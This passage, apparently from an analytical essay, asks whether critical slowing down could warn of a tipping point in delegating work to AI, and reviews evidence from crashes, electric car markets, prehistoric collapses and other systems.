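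Now take γ = 0.1 and an industry with no automation. A fad raises the automated share of work to 5%. As long as firms expect automation to fail, they move the work back at about 20% of the industry's total per year, and the fad is over in three months. If they come to expect full automation instead, the share rises by about 8 percentage points a year at first and reaches 100% in a little over six years. The costs, earnings and discount rate are the same in both cases, so the quick recovery from the fad couldn't have shown which outcome was coming.

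### Fast recovery as a risk

In *Increasing Returns, Industrialization and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium*, Matsuyama (1991) similarly concluded that history alone cannot in general determine where a poor country's economy ends up, and that self-fulfilling expectations often make it possible to escape from a state without industry.

Frankel and Pauzner (2000), in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*, use a simplified version of Matsuyama's model in which people can switch sectors only at random moments. For firms, these could be the dates when contracts expire. Suppose they come at a rate of δ per year, and nobody has automated yet. If every firm automates at its next opportunity, the share after t years is 1 − exp(−δt). The first firm to switch loses money early and gains later, until its own next opportunity. The expected total is

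β[(1 − x*)/(r + δ) − 1/(r + 2δ)]

which is positive if x* is below δ/(r + 2δ). With a break-even share of 40% and a discount rate of 10%, δ must exceed 0.2. Expectations alone can thus start a takeoff if contracts last less than five years on average.

The rate δ is also the recovery rate, because while firms expect automation to stay rare, any firm that has tried it returns to human work at its next opportunity. With ten-year contracts, the recovery rate is 0.1 per year, the autocorrelation of yearly figures is 0.90, and no change in expectations can start a takeoff. With two-year contracts, the recovery rate is 0.5, the autocorrelation is 0.61, and a change in expectations could start one at any time. An analyst who looked for slow recovery would therefore worry about the industry with ten-year contracts, when the one with two-year contracts is at risk.

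Frankel and Pauzner argue that such prophecies no longer determine the outcome once conditions keep changing at random. In their example, the price of oil determines whether manufacturing or cottage production pays better. Above $1,000 a barrel, everyone prefers cottage production whatever others do. At $999, the price may well pass $1,000 before a worker can switch again, so cottage production is still the better choice. It is then also better at $998, because the price may soon reach $999, and so on downwards. A similar argument starts from very cheap oil and works upwards. Together, the two arguments might settle what people do above, say, $50 and below $10. Between these prices, the choice depends on the present size of each sector, and any given series of prices has only one possible outcome.

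This makes the outcome depend on history again, but it doesn't restore the warning. In the model, everyone switches in one direction on one side of a dividing line and in the opposite direction on the other. Until the economy reaches the line, small deviations die out at the same rate, δ, however close the line is.

The switch is so abrupt partly because everyone in the model is alike. Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann argue in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy* that models with identical people exaggerate the role of self-fulfilling prophecies, because enough variety in individual productivity can leave only one outcome. Greater variety also removed the second stable state in the adoption model, where people don't look ahead.

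### Hidden opinions

Expectations can also shift when people find out what others really think. The economist Timur Kuran used this to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents. People who disliked their government pretended to support it while open opposition was rare and dangerous. Each of them might have joined a large enough protest, but nobody knew how many others felt the same way. In May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened, the official results of East Germany's local elections gave the government's candidates almost 99% of the vote.

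Granovetter's threshold model predicts slowing before a fold, but an analyst could detect it only with a record of many small protests that grew and faded. A police state tries to prevent both the protests and the record. People can keep supporting the regime in public while their private support declines.

Delegation can be hidden in the same way. Suppose hospital rules require doctors to check every AI diagnosis, but most doctors now sign without reading. Official figures show no delegation. If a court case reveals the practice and the hospitals then drop the rule, recorded delegation jumps within weeks, although the doctors stopped checking years earlier. If the hospitals enforce the rule instead, the delegation never appears in the figures.

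### What stock markets show

Stock traders have a strong incentive to look ahead, so market crashes are a useful test. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, examined daily closing values of the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They removed the slow trend and computed the indicators in a sliding window of 500 trading days. They then used Kendall's tau to measure whether each indicator rose in the 250 days before a crash. Tau equals 1 for an uninterrupted rise and is close to 0 when there is no trend.

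Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but lag-1 autocorrelation rose weakly or not at all. Guttal and colleagues found the same broad pattern in the S&P 500 and NASDAQ before the last three crashes, and in the German DAX and British FTSE in 2000 and 2008.

They then searched 115 years of Dow Jones data for every period in which variance and a related measure rose with a tau above 0.9. Of the 16 they found, five came before the four big crashes, four came before smaller crises such as the panic of 1907, and seven were false alarms. The signals also gave little idea of when a crash would come. By the dates in the study, one began about eight weeks before the 1973 oil shock and another more than four years before the dot-com crash.

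Guttal and colleagues conclude that growing shocks, rather than a nearby fold, probably caused the crashes, which is called noise-induced tipping. When they strengthened the noise in a simple model with two stable states, the variance rose before the system tipped but the autocorrelation didn't, which matches the pattern in the markets.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, got a different result for 1987. They studied six daily series before four crises, using samples of 200 and 500 trading days with windows of 100 and 250. Besides autocorrelation and variance, they computed mutual information, which can also detect non-linear dependence between one day and the next. The two studies overlap in three cases:

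| Crisis and index | Guttal and colleagues | Diks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | No slowing | Evidence of slowing |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | No slowing | Mixed or insignificant |
| Financial crisis 2008, S&P 500 | No slowing | Mixed or insignificant |

Diks and colleagues also got mixed or insignificant results for Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before the Asian crisis of 1997, and for two measures of credit risk and expected volatility in 2008. They note that the two teams chose different settings for the analysis. If slowing appears before Black Monday only with certain windows, the evidence for slowing is weak. One positive case could also be luck, given six series, two sample lengths and three indicators.

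However, slowing may never be able to appear in stock prices. If prices reliably took a month to recover from a bad day, traders could buy that evening and profit, and their purchases would remove the delay. This leaves prices close to a random walk, in which each day's change is unrelated to the last and the price has no level to return to. Diks and colleagues analysed prices instead of daily returns partly because the autocorrelation of returns is usually close to zero.

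The autocorrelation of a detrended random walk depends on how the analyst removed the trend, while its variance depends on how turbulent the market is. If turbulence grows before a crash, variance rises but autocorrelation doesn't, even if the market never had a stable equilibrium that it could lose. This probably explains some, but not all, of what Guttal and colleagues found. Before the 2000 crash, for example, the variance of the detrended Dow Jones index rose consistently, but the volatility of its returns didn't.

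Markets are therefore an extreme case. Nobody can make quick money from knowing that tax offices will return to 30% delegation after a scandal, so traders have no reason to act on that recovery and erase it from the data. The warning also seems more likely to survive in slower markets. Diks and colleagues cite a study by Tan and Cheong that found critical slowing down in the American housing market around the subprime crisis. Houses take months to sell and are expensive to trade, so a mispriced house is harder to exploit than a mispriced share.

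Relations between markets may also hold information that a single price lacks. Diks and colleagues mention a study that detected a warning in how information spread among interest-rate contracts before the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* describes other research that looks for changes in financial networks. For delegation, the equivalent would be data on which firms follow which others when they adopt AI, which are much harder to get than prices.

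### Decisions that follow the past

Much delegation probably depends more on the past than share prices do. A ministry renews its software when the contract ends, its staff work as they were trained, and managers copy what worked last year. In Krugman's model, slow adjustment makes history matter more relative to expectations, because earnings stay near their present level for a long time whatever people expect. A high discount rate has the same effect, because distant gains count for little. A manager who will change jobs in three years may well discount the future at 30%, and at that rate the overlap in the numerical case is narrow or absent.

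Slow adjustment alone removes the overlap only if it is very slow. At a discount rate of 10%, γ must be below 0.00625, so firms would never move more than about 1.25% of the work per year.

Adserà and Ray (1998), in *History and Coordination Failure*, make a stronger case for history, which holds however patient people are. Suppose that firms benefit from other firms' automation only after a delay, however short. A firm that expects a takeoff then does better to wait until automation pays. Every firm has the same reason to wait, so none goes first and the takeoff never begins. The argument does not hold when waiting makes the move itself more expensive, as it does in Krugman's takeoff, where firms move work faster and faster and the cost of moving rises with the pace.

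The benefits of widespread AI use probably arrive late, because suppliers and customers take time to adapt to a firm's AI systems. This delay rewards firms that wait, as do falling prices. A shortage of computing capacity or of people who can install the systems would instead encourage firms to adopt early, as would a belief that latecomers will lose their customers for good. Adserà and Ray suggest that society may gain if early adopters are rewarded, because otherwise firms may never start using a useful technology. If the aim is to keep delegation reversible, the same reasoning favours arrangements that let firms wait without losing much.

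When history determines the outcome, people adjust roughly as they would if they considered only present returns, so the adoption model applies again, including the slowing down before its folds.

Training is harder to classify. The number of working accountants changes slowly, since most of them trained years ago. But students choose accounting today based on what they expect from the next forty years. If those expectations collapse, applications can halve in one year while employment hardly moves. Employment data would look backward-looking and stable, and would show critical slowing down late or not at all. Applications would drop suddenly, and the drop would be obvious without an early-warning indicator.

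### Reactions to the danger and to the warning

People also try to prevent losses that they see coming, and this can mute the signal. Take the equation dx/dt = a − x² again, with x as the strength of a profession. Suppose the government creates jobs whenever x falls below its usual level and cuts them whenever x rises above it, which adds 1 to the recovery rate. As conditions worsen, the indicators now change much less:

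| Conditions | Recovery rate without the policy | Recovery rate with it | Autocorrelation without the policy | Autocorrelation with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| a = 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

With shocks of constant strength, the variance roughly doubles instead of growing fivefold.

The policy makes the profession safer, but less than the indicators suggest. Without a policy, the recovery rate in this equation equals the distance between the stable and unstable equilibria, so an analyst who measured a rate of 1.4 would infer a margin of 1.4. If the budget limits the government's push to 0.12, then in a serious crisis dx/dt is at most 0.16 − x², which puts the unstable equilibrium at −0.4. The stable one is at 0.2, so the real margin is 0.6. The government can absorb ordinary shocks almost perfectly and still lack the means to deal with a large one.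 Any record of how well the profession recovers should therefore include the government's spending.

Chris Bauch and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2016 model of old-growth forests in Oregon and the people who decide whether to protect them. The human response could make the early-warning signal weaker than in a model of the forest alone. It could also keep the forest permanently close to collapse, because people protected it when it was in danger and became complacent once it seemed safe.

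People also react to a published warning. If a statistics office announces that accounting is close to a tipping point, students may avoid the subject and bring the collapse forward. If firms respond by training more accountants and prevent the collapse, the warning looks like a false alarm even though it worked. A warning about a lake can change the outcome only if somebody manages the lake.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that anticipation of advanced AI could cause the break. A technological singularity is a supposed threshold beyond which AI transforms the world. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's responses to the expected threshold become strong enough to redirect AI's development, which could happen before such AI exists. People who believed the prediction might then stop the predicted development, which would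 make the prediction false.

Jedlička also makes this criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, objecting that their feedback loops only ever reinforce the loss of influence, as if people would watch it happen without organising. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI threatens now are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. What people believe may matter more than what is true, because the public can be just as angry at AI over layoffs that bad management caused.

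Such a break could restore or destroy human influence. Jedlička imagines that groups whose income depends on AI could unite against those who have lost jobs or autonomy, and that either side might win. Suppressing a revolt could entrench the existing order for decades.

The argument makes a smooth decline less certain, but it doesn't show that resistance will be strong enough to change the outcome. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, since strikes lose force as employers need fewer workers. On that view, resistance would have to come early to succeed. Jedlička thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, seemingly "out of the blue".

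## Did earlier technology changes show the warning?

If critical slowing down can warn of changes in how people live and work, it should have appeared before earlier technologies displaced their rivals. The main evidence concerns electric cars. Buying a car is more like delegating work than trading shares is, because people decide rarely, they notice what their neighbours do, and nobody makes money by speeding up the market's recovery from a shock.

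### Adverts for used electric cars

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, examined adverts on Auto Trader, the largest British website for buying and selling cars. About 94% of the adverts were for used cars. They calculated the daily share of advert views that went to fully electric cars from the start of 2018 to July 2023. They suspected that the market has two stable states, one dominated by petrol and diesel cars and one by electric cars, and that the petrol and diesel state was losing stability. They call the indicators of this loss early opportunity signals because they would welcome the switch to electric cars.

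Interest in electric cars jumped when the government announced a ban on new petrol cars in February 2020, when it brought the ban forward in November 2020, when fuel ran short in September 2021, and when petrol prices rose sharply in March and June 2022. For each of these five jumps, Boulton and colleagues counted the days until the share had fallen 75% of the way back. From the third jump on, each took longer to fade than the one before, and the last took more than six times as long as the one in November 2020. If the decay were exponential, the recovery rate would have fallen to less than a sixth of its November 2020 value. Boulton and colleagues say they can't judge the significance of a trend over five events.

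They also computed the usual indicators, lag-1 autocorrelation and variance, in a sliding two-year window after removing the trend with a 50-day moving average. Autocorrelation rose with a Kendall's tau of 0.758, and variance with a tau of 0.885. To see whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the detrended daily values 10,000 times and repeated the calculation. Only 1.6% of the shuffled series had a stronger rise in autocorrelation, and fewer than 0.1% had a stronger rise in variance. Both indicators also rose with a range of other windows and moving averages.

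### Could the indicators have risen without slowing?

The timing of the news could explain part of the rise. The earliest two-year window, which ends around the end of 2019, contains none of the five events, while every window that ends after June 2022 contains three or four. Suppose that ordinary daily fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated from day to day, and that each event causes a spike of 10 that halves every day. A window without events then has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0. With three events, the variance rises to 1.55 and the autocorrelation to 0.18, even though every spike fades at the same speed.

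Boulton and colleagues agree that the events raise the autocorrelation and aren't the white noise the method assumes. They report that both indicators still rise when they remove the spikes with a moving average that follows the data more closely.

Lennart Baumgärtner, one of the paper's two referees, doubted that shuffling the data was a sufficient test. Boulton and colleagues replied that they destroyed the memory in the data to find out what trends chance alone would produce. But that makes the 1.6% the probability that a series with no memory would show such a trend, and a market can have a memory that stays constant. Shuffling also scatters the runs of high days that follow each event, and these runs make the indicators jump. A fairer comparison would use artificial series with the same five events and a constant recovery rate.

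Another weakness of the variance is that it can grow without any slowing, because fluctuations in a small share tend to grow with the share. If the share of views quadruples and a news story always raises it by half, the variance becomes 16 times as large.

The longer recovery times are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on a window. But the early events were announcements and the later ones were fuel problems. An announcement is over in a day, whereas petrol can stay expensive for weeks, and people may keep looking at electric cars for that long. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each recovery relative to its own spike controls for such differences, but this accounts for the spike's height and not for how long its cause lasts.

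They also divided the adverts by price. Among cars costing £10,000 to £20,000, the electric share of views took off in December 2022, and they suggest that this part of the market may have tipped. They chose this price range because the data seemed to show a tipping point there, but the tau for autocorrelation beforehand was only a little above 0.5. The highest tau, 0.763, was for cars costing £55,000 to £60,000, which they don't single out as having tipped. Most of the trends by price were not statistically significant.

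The take-off also has a plausible outside cause. Sales of new electric cars surged in 2020, many on three-year leases, and these cars started to reach the used market in 2023. Prices fell, and in several parts of the market a three-year-old electric car soon cost the same as its petrol equivalent. Boulton and colleagues think the extra supply drove the increase in views. Buyers responding to a lower price would produce the same increase in a market with only one stable state.

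### The market share of petrol and diesel cars

In 2026 Jean-Francois Mercure, Timothy Lenton and colleagues published *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*. According to the University of Exeter's *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*, they analysed car sales from 2016 to 2023 and found exponential growth across 32 countries, with electric sales doubling every 1.0 years in China, 1.3 years in the EU and 1.7 years in the United States. To look for critical slowing down, they examined conventional cars' market share in the years before the pandemic and found that its fluctuations had become larger and slower. newmobility.news' *The point of no return* reports that this pattern appeared in Europe and China, and that the researchers don't claim that the United States has tipped.

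Global Tipping Points' *Resilience change prior to the EV transition tipping point* (2023) reports an earlier test of the same kind for individual countries. It covers the market share of conventional cars from January 2009 to December 2019, just before electric sales surged. Autocorrelation and variance both rose in the UK, France and China. In Germany, which also switched abruptly, the change in autocorrelation was unconvincing. In the United States, where no abrupt change had occurred, neither indicator rose.

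This is a better test than the advert study because it includes a market that didn't switch, the United States. But five markets is a small sample. If each had an even chance of matching the prediction, at least four of the five would match 19% of the time. The three European markets also shared many carmakers and, until 2020, the same EU rules, so they aren't independent cases.

In 2020, stricter EU limits on the average emissions of new cars took effect, and carmakers could meet them by selling more electric models. This sudden change could have caused the surge in electric car sales even if the old equilibrium was stable the year before. Mercure attributes the switch to a combination of subsidies and rules that required manufacturers to sell electric cars.

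### S-curve or tipping point?

Baumgärtner's main objection was that the advert study didn't define a tipping point. New technologies often grow exponentially for decades and then level off, so it was unclear which moment on such an S-curve would count as tipping.

Boulton and colleagues replied that the tipping point is a critical mass, the share of adopters at which one more adopter eventually leads most other people to adopt. They listed several mechanisms that could create one. Early buyers tell others about their cars, production gets cheaper with experience, and more electric cars bring more charging points.

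This definition doesn't separate S-curves from folds. If a technology spreads only by word of mouth, the first adopter is already a critical mass, and the petrol state was never stable. In a market with two stable states, the critical mass is the unstable equilibrium between them. A subsidy can push sales past it without any critical slowing down. We should expect slowing only when the critical mass itself shrinks towards the present share of adopters.

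Gianluca Grimalda, the other referee, pointed out that a car market might have a range of equilibria, from no electric cars to only electric cars, with supply equal to demand in each. A tipping point requires another mechanism, such as buyers waiting for manufacturers to invest while manufacturers wait for buyers. Boulton and colleagues answered that the market meets all the conditions for alternative stable states. They cited the early 1900s, when steam, electric and petrol cars coexisted until petrol cars quickly took over.

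Whether these mechanisms create two stable states depends on how large a market we consider. British buyers have little effect on the world price of batteries, so for the UK alone, cheaper batteries belong mostly to the private benefit b in the adoption model. They belong to the social pull J only for the world as a whole, or perhaps for China, which accounted for 63% of electric car sales in 2025 according to BloombergNEF's *Electric Vehicle Outlook 2026* (2026). Charging points are a better candidate for a British tipping point, because British drivers determine how many it pays to build. Manufacturers also don't forget how to make cheap batteries when sales fall, so the change is hard to reverse even without a fold.

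Grimalda thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to use a few slow recoveries in advert views to predict a switch. Boulton and colleagues agreed that a tipping point was "not yet firmly established" and softened their wording. Their independent evidence is that Norway's market had already tipped, but they describe its path as a classic S-curve, so the same objection applies.

### Sales since the warning

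The advert study doesn't give a date or share of sales for judging whether its prediction failed. An earlier account of the study, Global Tipping Points' *Changes detectable in other social data?* (2023), says only that electric cars "may rapidly gain the majority of view share". A stricter test would have counted the prediction as wrong if the indicators rose in a market that then didn't switch to electric cars, if they stayed flat in one that did, or if a market that had supposedly tipped fell back once its subsidies ended.

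The table compares the 2023 test with later sales figures from Boulton and colleagues, BloombergNEF, newmobility.news and Nelder (2026), in *EVs Are Dusting ICE*.

| Market | Indicators, 2009 to 2019 | Later sales of electric cars |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Both rose | 16.5% of new cars in 2023, over 18% in 2024 |
| France | Both rose | 41.7% of new cars in September 2026 |
| China | Both rose | 63% of all electric cars sold worldwide in 2025 |
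| Germany | Autocorrelation unconvincing | 34.6% of new cars in September 2026 |
| United States | Neither rose | Down 28% in early 2026 on a year earlier |

The predicted direction is right in every market where both indicators rose, but extending the sales curves would have given much the same prediction. The indicators would have been more useful if they had distinguished markets that the sales curves could not. But Germany, where the signal was weak, now has a share close to that of France.

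It's also doubtful that electric car adoption in Europe has sustained its own growth since 2020. In the adoption model with two stable states, the share climbs almost to 100% after the fold without any further improvement in the technology. In the EU, fully electric cars still had only 16.1% of the market in the first nine months of 2025. They reached 22.7% in the same months of 2026, when, as Nelder describes, war had closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices had soared. Subsidies and cheaper models also helped, so the increase is weak evidence of how the market would have grown without these outside influences.

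Removing support is a more informative test. Electric car sales fell after the American government withdrew its purchase incentives in 2025, which fits the view that the United States had not passed a tipping point. Germany fits the theory less well. It abruptly ended its purchase subsidy in December 2023, and registrations of fully electric cars fell by about 27% the following year. Registrations have since recovered strongly, and the market didn't return to its pre-2020 state, but the shift was less self-sustaining than the word "irreversible" suggests.

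More such tests are coming. Mishra (2026), in *Starmer expected to dilute UK electric vehicle sales targets*, reports that the British government was preparing to relax its sales requirements by giving hybrids a larger role, and France and Germany have agreed to soften proposed EU emission rules. If the electric share keeps rising after the rules loosen and petrol gets cheaper, the claim of a tipping point will look stronger, though the rise might only mean that electric cars have become the better product.

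World sales of electric cars are still growing, but more slowly. *The car industry didn't see this coming* (Rosenow, 2026) puts sales of fully electric cars at 330,000 in 2015 and 14 million in 2025. Sales doubled every 1.8 years on average over that decade, but at the 2025 growth rate of 27% they would take 2.9 years to double. BloombergNEF forecasts 11% growth in electric car sales for 2026 and has slightly lowered its long-term outlook. Growth along an S-curve slows like this whether or not there is a tipping point.

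### Substitutions that are complete

Nobody seems to have tested the indicators on a completed substitution, such as the change from horses to motor vehicles or from sail to steam. An analyst testing one would already know the outcome and could check whether the old technology ever came back.

The records may be too short, though. Boulton and colleagues note that cars replaced horse-drawn carriages over roughly a decade in the early 20th century, after some 20 years of change and competing technologies. Yearly statistics would contain about 20 observations before the switch, enough for two separate ten-year windows. If the true autocorrelation rose from 0.4 in the early window to 0.7 in the late one, the typical error in the measured difference would be about 0.37, larger than the 0.3 rise.

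Modern records contain more frequent measurements but don't necessarily cover longer periods. The market shares in the 2023 test cover 11 years before the surge, or 132 months. Monthly figures help if the market recovers from a shock within a few months. If recovery takes several years, as it may when people keep their cars for a long time, 11 years contain only a few recoveries, however often sales are recorded.

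Norway would be a natural place to test the method because its switch to electric cars is nearly complete. Fully electric cars made up 98.8% of new registrations there in September 2026. Mobile phones could be used to check for false alarms. By Michard and Bouchaud's test, they probably spread without a tipping point, so a rise in the indicators before phones took off would be a false alarm.

### From car markets to delegation

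Spending on AI is the nearest equivalent to car sales for delegation. Companies record their subscriptions and computing bills in detail, and an analyst could look for slowing there. But spending doesn't measure how much people defer to AI, since a hospital pays the same for a system whether its doctors weigh each suggestion or accept them all. People don't buy or sell AI's influence over decisions, so no website records searches for it, and it has no price that could reach parity with an alternative's.

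Even in the car market, the result depends on which cars count as electric. Fully electric cars had 22.7% of the EU market in the first nine months of 2026. Nelder reports a 69% share for "electrified" cars, which suggests that the switch has largely happened, but most of the difference is hybrids, which run partly on petrol. Much of the work delegated to AI is also still partly done by people. If an official edits a decision that AI has drafted, one statistician might count it as delegated and another might not, and a change in the usual practice could make either count jump.

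Advert views also react faster than sales. Boulton and colleagues chose views because looking at an advert takes no effort, so people respond within days, while purchases are rare and delayed. A record of how often people try AI tools would have the same advantage, but it would mostly measure curiosity. Curiosity within a ministry can return to normal in a week, while the ministry's contract and staff cuts last for years. A record of contracts or staffing is closer to what matters for human influence, but it contains far fewer recoveries.

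The studies of electric cars could draw on Norway, which had gone through most of the change before other countries began. No country has yet gone through a loss of human influence to AI, so no comparable case shows where a tipping point might lie or whether one exists. A car buyer who regrets going electric can also buy a petrol car next time, whereas people who have lost influence may no longer have a say in whether to get it back.

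A signal of lost stability is also useful to anyone who wants the switch to happen. Boulton and colleagues hope that governments, firms and investors will use it to choose when to push a market towards electric cars, since a small push has the most effect when the old state is weak. An AI company could similarly time a price cut for when a profession is slow to return to human work after each trial of AI. The company would probably have better data than any regulator, because it can see every day who uses its systems and who stops.

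## How often has the method been right?

The tests on electric cars included only one market that hadn't switched, the United States. Judging a warning method requires both its hit rate, which is how often a warning appears when a collapse is coming, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often one appears when none is. Researchers have also looked for critical slowing down in prehistoric villages, vaccine opinion, schoolwork, lakes and beehives. Most of these studies report something like a hit rate, but few report a false-alarm rate.

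### Records that end in collapse

Researchers usually test the method on systems known to have collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show how this exaggerates the method's success. They simulated 1,000 animal populations with random births and deaths. A population above a certain threshold returned to a stable size, while one below it died out. Outside conditions never changed, so no population was approaching a fold. Even so, 266 fell below the threshold by chance and collapsed.

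Boettiger and Hastings then analysed these 266 populations as if they were historical cases, cutting off each record just before the collapse. In many of them, variance and autocorrelation had risen more strongly than in identical populations that survived. A stable population is pulled back towards its average whenever it strays, so it can reach the threshold only through a quick run of losses. During such a run, each observation is close to the one before, which raises the autocorrelation. The run also takes the population far from its average, which raises the variance, but the population's recovery rate stays the same throughout.

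Cutting off the records earlier would remove the run of losses, but in a real record nobody knows where that run begins. If the system was approaching a fold, an earlier cut would also remove the strongest part of the signal. Boettiger and Hastings had more success fitting a model of an approaching fold to each of the 266 records, which didn't detect a fold in any of them. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large swing can mislead in the same way, even if the system then returns to normal.

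The fallacy in the title comes from a Californian trial. A mathematician testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the court convicted a man who matched it. The state's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1968 because several innocent people in a large population might match. Similarly, most warnings may be false alarms even if most collapses follow a warning.

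### Prehistoric societies

In 2016, Sean Downey and two colleagues looked for critical slowing down in the populations of Neolithic Europe. These populations boomed after farming arrived and later collapsed, according to the University of Maryland's *New Research By Sean Downey and Randall Haas Uncovers Warning Signs*. The team estimated population sizes from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more remains to date. In seven of nine regions, both autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse.

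The team also tested the reverse, looking for signals first and then checking whether a collapse followed. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) reports that they found the signals remarkably accurate. However, such a test can measure false alarms only if it includes regions that never collapsed, and the seven-out-of-nine result comes from regions that collapsed.

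The warnings were also imprecise about timing. IFLScience's *Warning Signs Detected For Collapse Of Ancient Populations* reports that the population around what is now Paris collapsed about 6,225 years ago, after warnings 6,800 and 6,300 years ago. The first warning came almost six centuries before the collapse. If we allow that much time for a collapse to follow, few warnings will be wrong.

Pueblo societies in the south-western United States left a much more precise record, because tree rings show the year people felled their building timber. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses eight centuries of these dates to track building activity. Construction boomed and collapsed repeatedly, and after most collapses people changed where they lived, how they built and what pottery they made. Autocorrelation rose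 before four of the five collapses.

To test whether chance could explain this, Scheffer and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series for each period, with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations as the real series. They estimated a 0.4% probability that such strong trends would arise by chance. This is a fairer test than the shuffling in the study of car adverts, because the artificial series preserve how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. But every period of growth in the record ended in a collapse, so there was no stable society for comparison.

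The collapse without a signal was the most drastic, when the whole farming population left the region in the late 13th century. Scheffer and colleagues attribute it to outside causes, including drought and pressure from other groups. They may be right, but if we take a missing signal to mean that the cause came from outside, no missed collapse can count against the method.

*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares Mesa Verde and Zuni, two Pueblo regions that both suffered from drought but had different outcomes. It uses the sizes of more than 2,500 dwellings from the two regions. Everyone eventually left Mesa Verde. At Zuni, people moved from scattered houses into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms within a generation, but they stayed in the region.

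Spielmann and colleagues expected the variance in settlement size to be lower at Zuni, but it rose in both regions, so as a warning of abandonment it was right once and wrong once. They also measured the variance in the size of public buildings, as a sign of how diverse religious and political institutions had become, and found that it rose only at Mesa Verde. This difference is interesting, but a measure that rises in only one of two regions has an even chance of rising in the right one by chance alone.

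The two Pueblo studies also disagree about the same event. Scheffer and colleagues, who measured how building varied from year to year, found no signal before the depopulation that included the departure from Mesa Verde. Spielmann and colleagues, who measured how settlements differed from one another, did find one before that departure. Whether the method missed the region's most drastic collapse depends on which record we use.

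### Vaccines, schoolwork and hashtags

In 2017, Demetri Pananos, Chris Bauch and colleagues studied opinion about the measles vaccine, using tweets and Google searches from before and after the outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. Signs of slowing recovery grew for several years before the outbreak, in California and across the United States. Afterwards, recovery sped up. This reversal is better evidence than a rise alone, because a random trend would be unlikely to turn around at just that time.

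But the two records cover the same outbreak, and the national one includes California, so they amount to about one case. A comparison would need places where vaccination stayed high and no outbreak occurred. In the team's model, the tipping point leads to widespread vaccine refusal and large epidemics, and neither followed. The outbreak may have frightened people into vaccinating before they reached the tipping point, or they may never have been close to it.

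The highest hit rate comes from education. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) found warning signals in 88.2% of 9,401 students who stopped using an online maths programme before finishing their exercises. The paper describes the sample as consisting of dropouts, so there is no comparison group of students who carried on, and the 88.2% doesn't measure how well the signals distinguish the two groups.

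The rule for counting a signal was also lenient. Saqr and colleagues recalculated six indicators after each exercise and counted a signal if any one was unusually far from its earlier average twice in a row. The average student did 178 exercises, and the first 50 served as a starting window, which left nearly 130 opportunities for a signal. Consecutive values of an indicator come from almost the same data, so requiring two in a row excludes few signals. Two of the six indicators were the same measurement, because the study defined the return rate as 1 minus the autocorrelation. Students who carried on might well have met this rule almost as often as those who stopped.

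Saqr and colleagues regard the timing as further evidence, since 78% of the signals came in the second half of a student's record. But about 70% would fall there even if the signals were spread evenly after the starting window, which takes up 28% of an average record. Slightly fewer signals also came in the last quarter than in the third quarter, whereas slowing should be strongest just before a tipping point.

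Saqr and colleagues then say that about 14.5% of the students had early signals but did not later drop out, which contradicts their description of the sample. Among those whose scores they compared before and after the signal, 59% improved and 41% got worse. They count large changes in either direction as support for the method, although only 29% of all the changes were statistically significant. If dropping out, improving and getting worse all count as hits, almost no signal can count as a false alarm.

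Kuehn, Martens and Romero (2014), in *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity*, looked for warning signals in 476 million tweets from the second half of 2009. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas peaked. Kuehn and colleagues present this as a first step, because they knew the dates in advance. They found no warning before the surge of tweets about Michael Jackson's sudden death, and the spikes in tweets about flu were unpredictable too.

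The calendar probably explains the three successes better than a loss of stability does. People talk more about Christmas as it approaches, and a simple count of tweets shows the rise weeks ahead. Kuehn and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst who didn't know the date couldn't rule out that the talk would fade away. Tweets about AI could show the same pattern before an announced product launch.

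### Lakes and beehives

The method has produced some of its best results in ecology, but it does much worse with ordinary monitoring data. In 2016, Alena Gsell and colleagues tested four indicators on five freshwater ecosystems with well-understood abrupt changes. They found signals in most of the ecosystems, but the indicators often gave conflicting results. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues examined plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes fitted the theory of critical transitions, and most indicators predicted change no better than chance. The results also depended heavily on how the team processed the data.

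Unlike most of the studies of human societies, a study of honey bees had a comparison group. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperatures from ten hives in northern Italy. Beekeepers treated five of the hives against a parasitic mite and left the other five infested. All five treated colonies survived, and four of the five infested colonies collapsed.

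Proverbio and colleagues measured how well the trend in each indicator separated the colonies that collapsed from those that survived, with a score of 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

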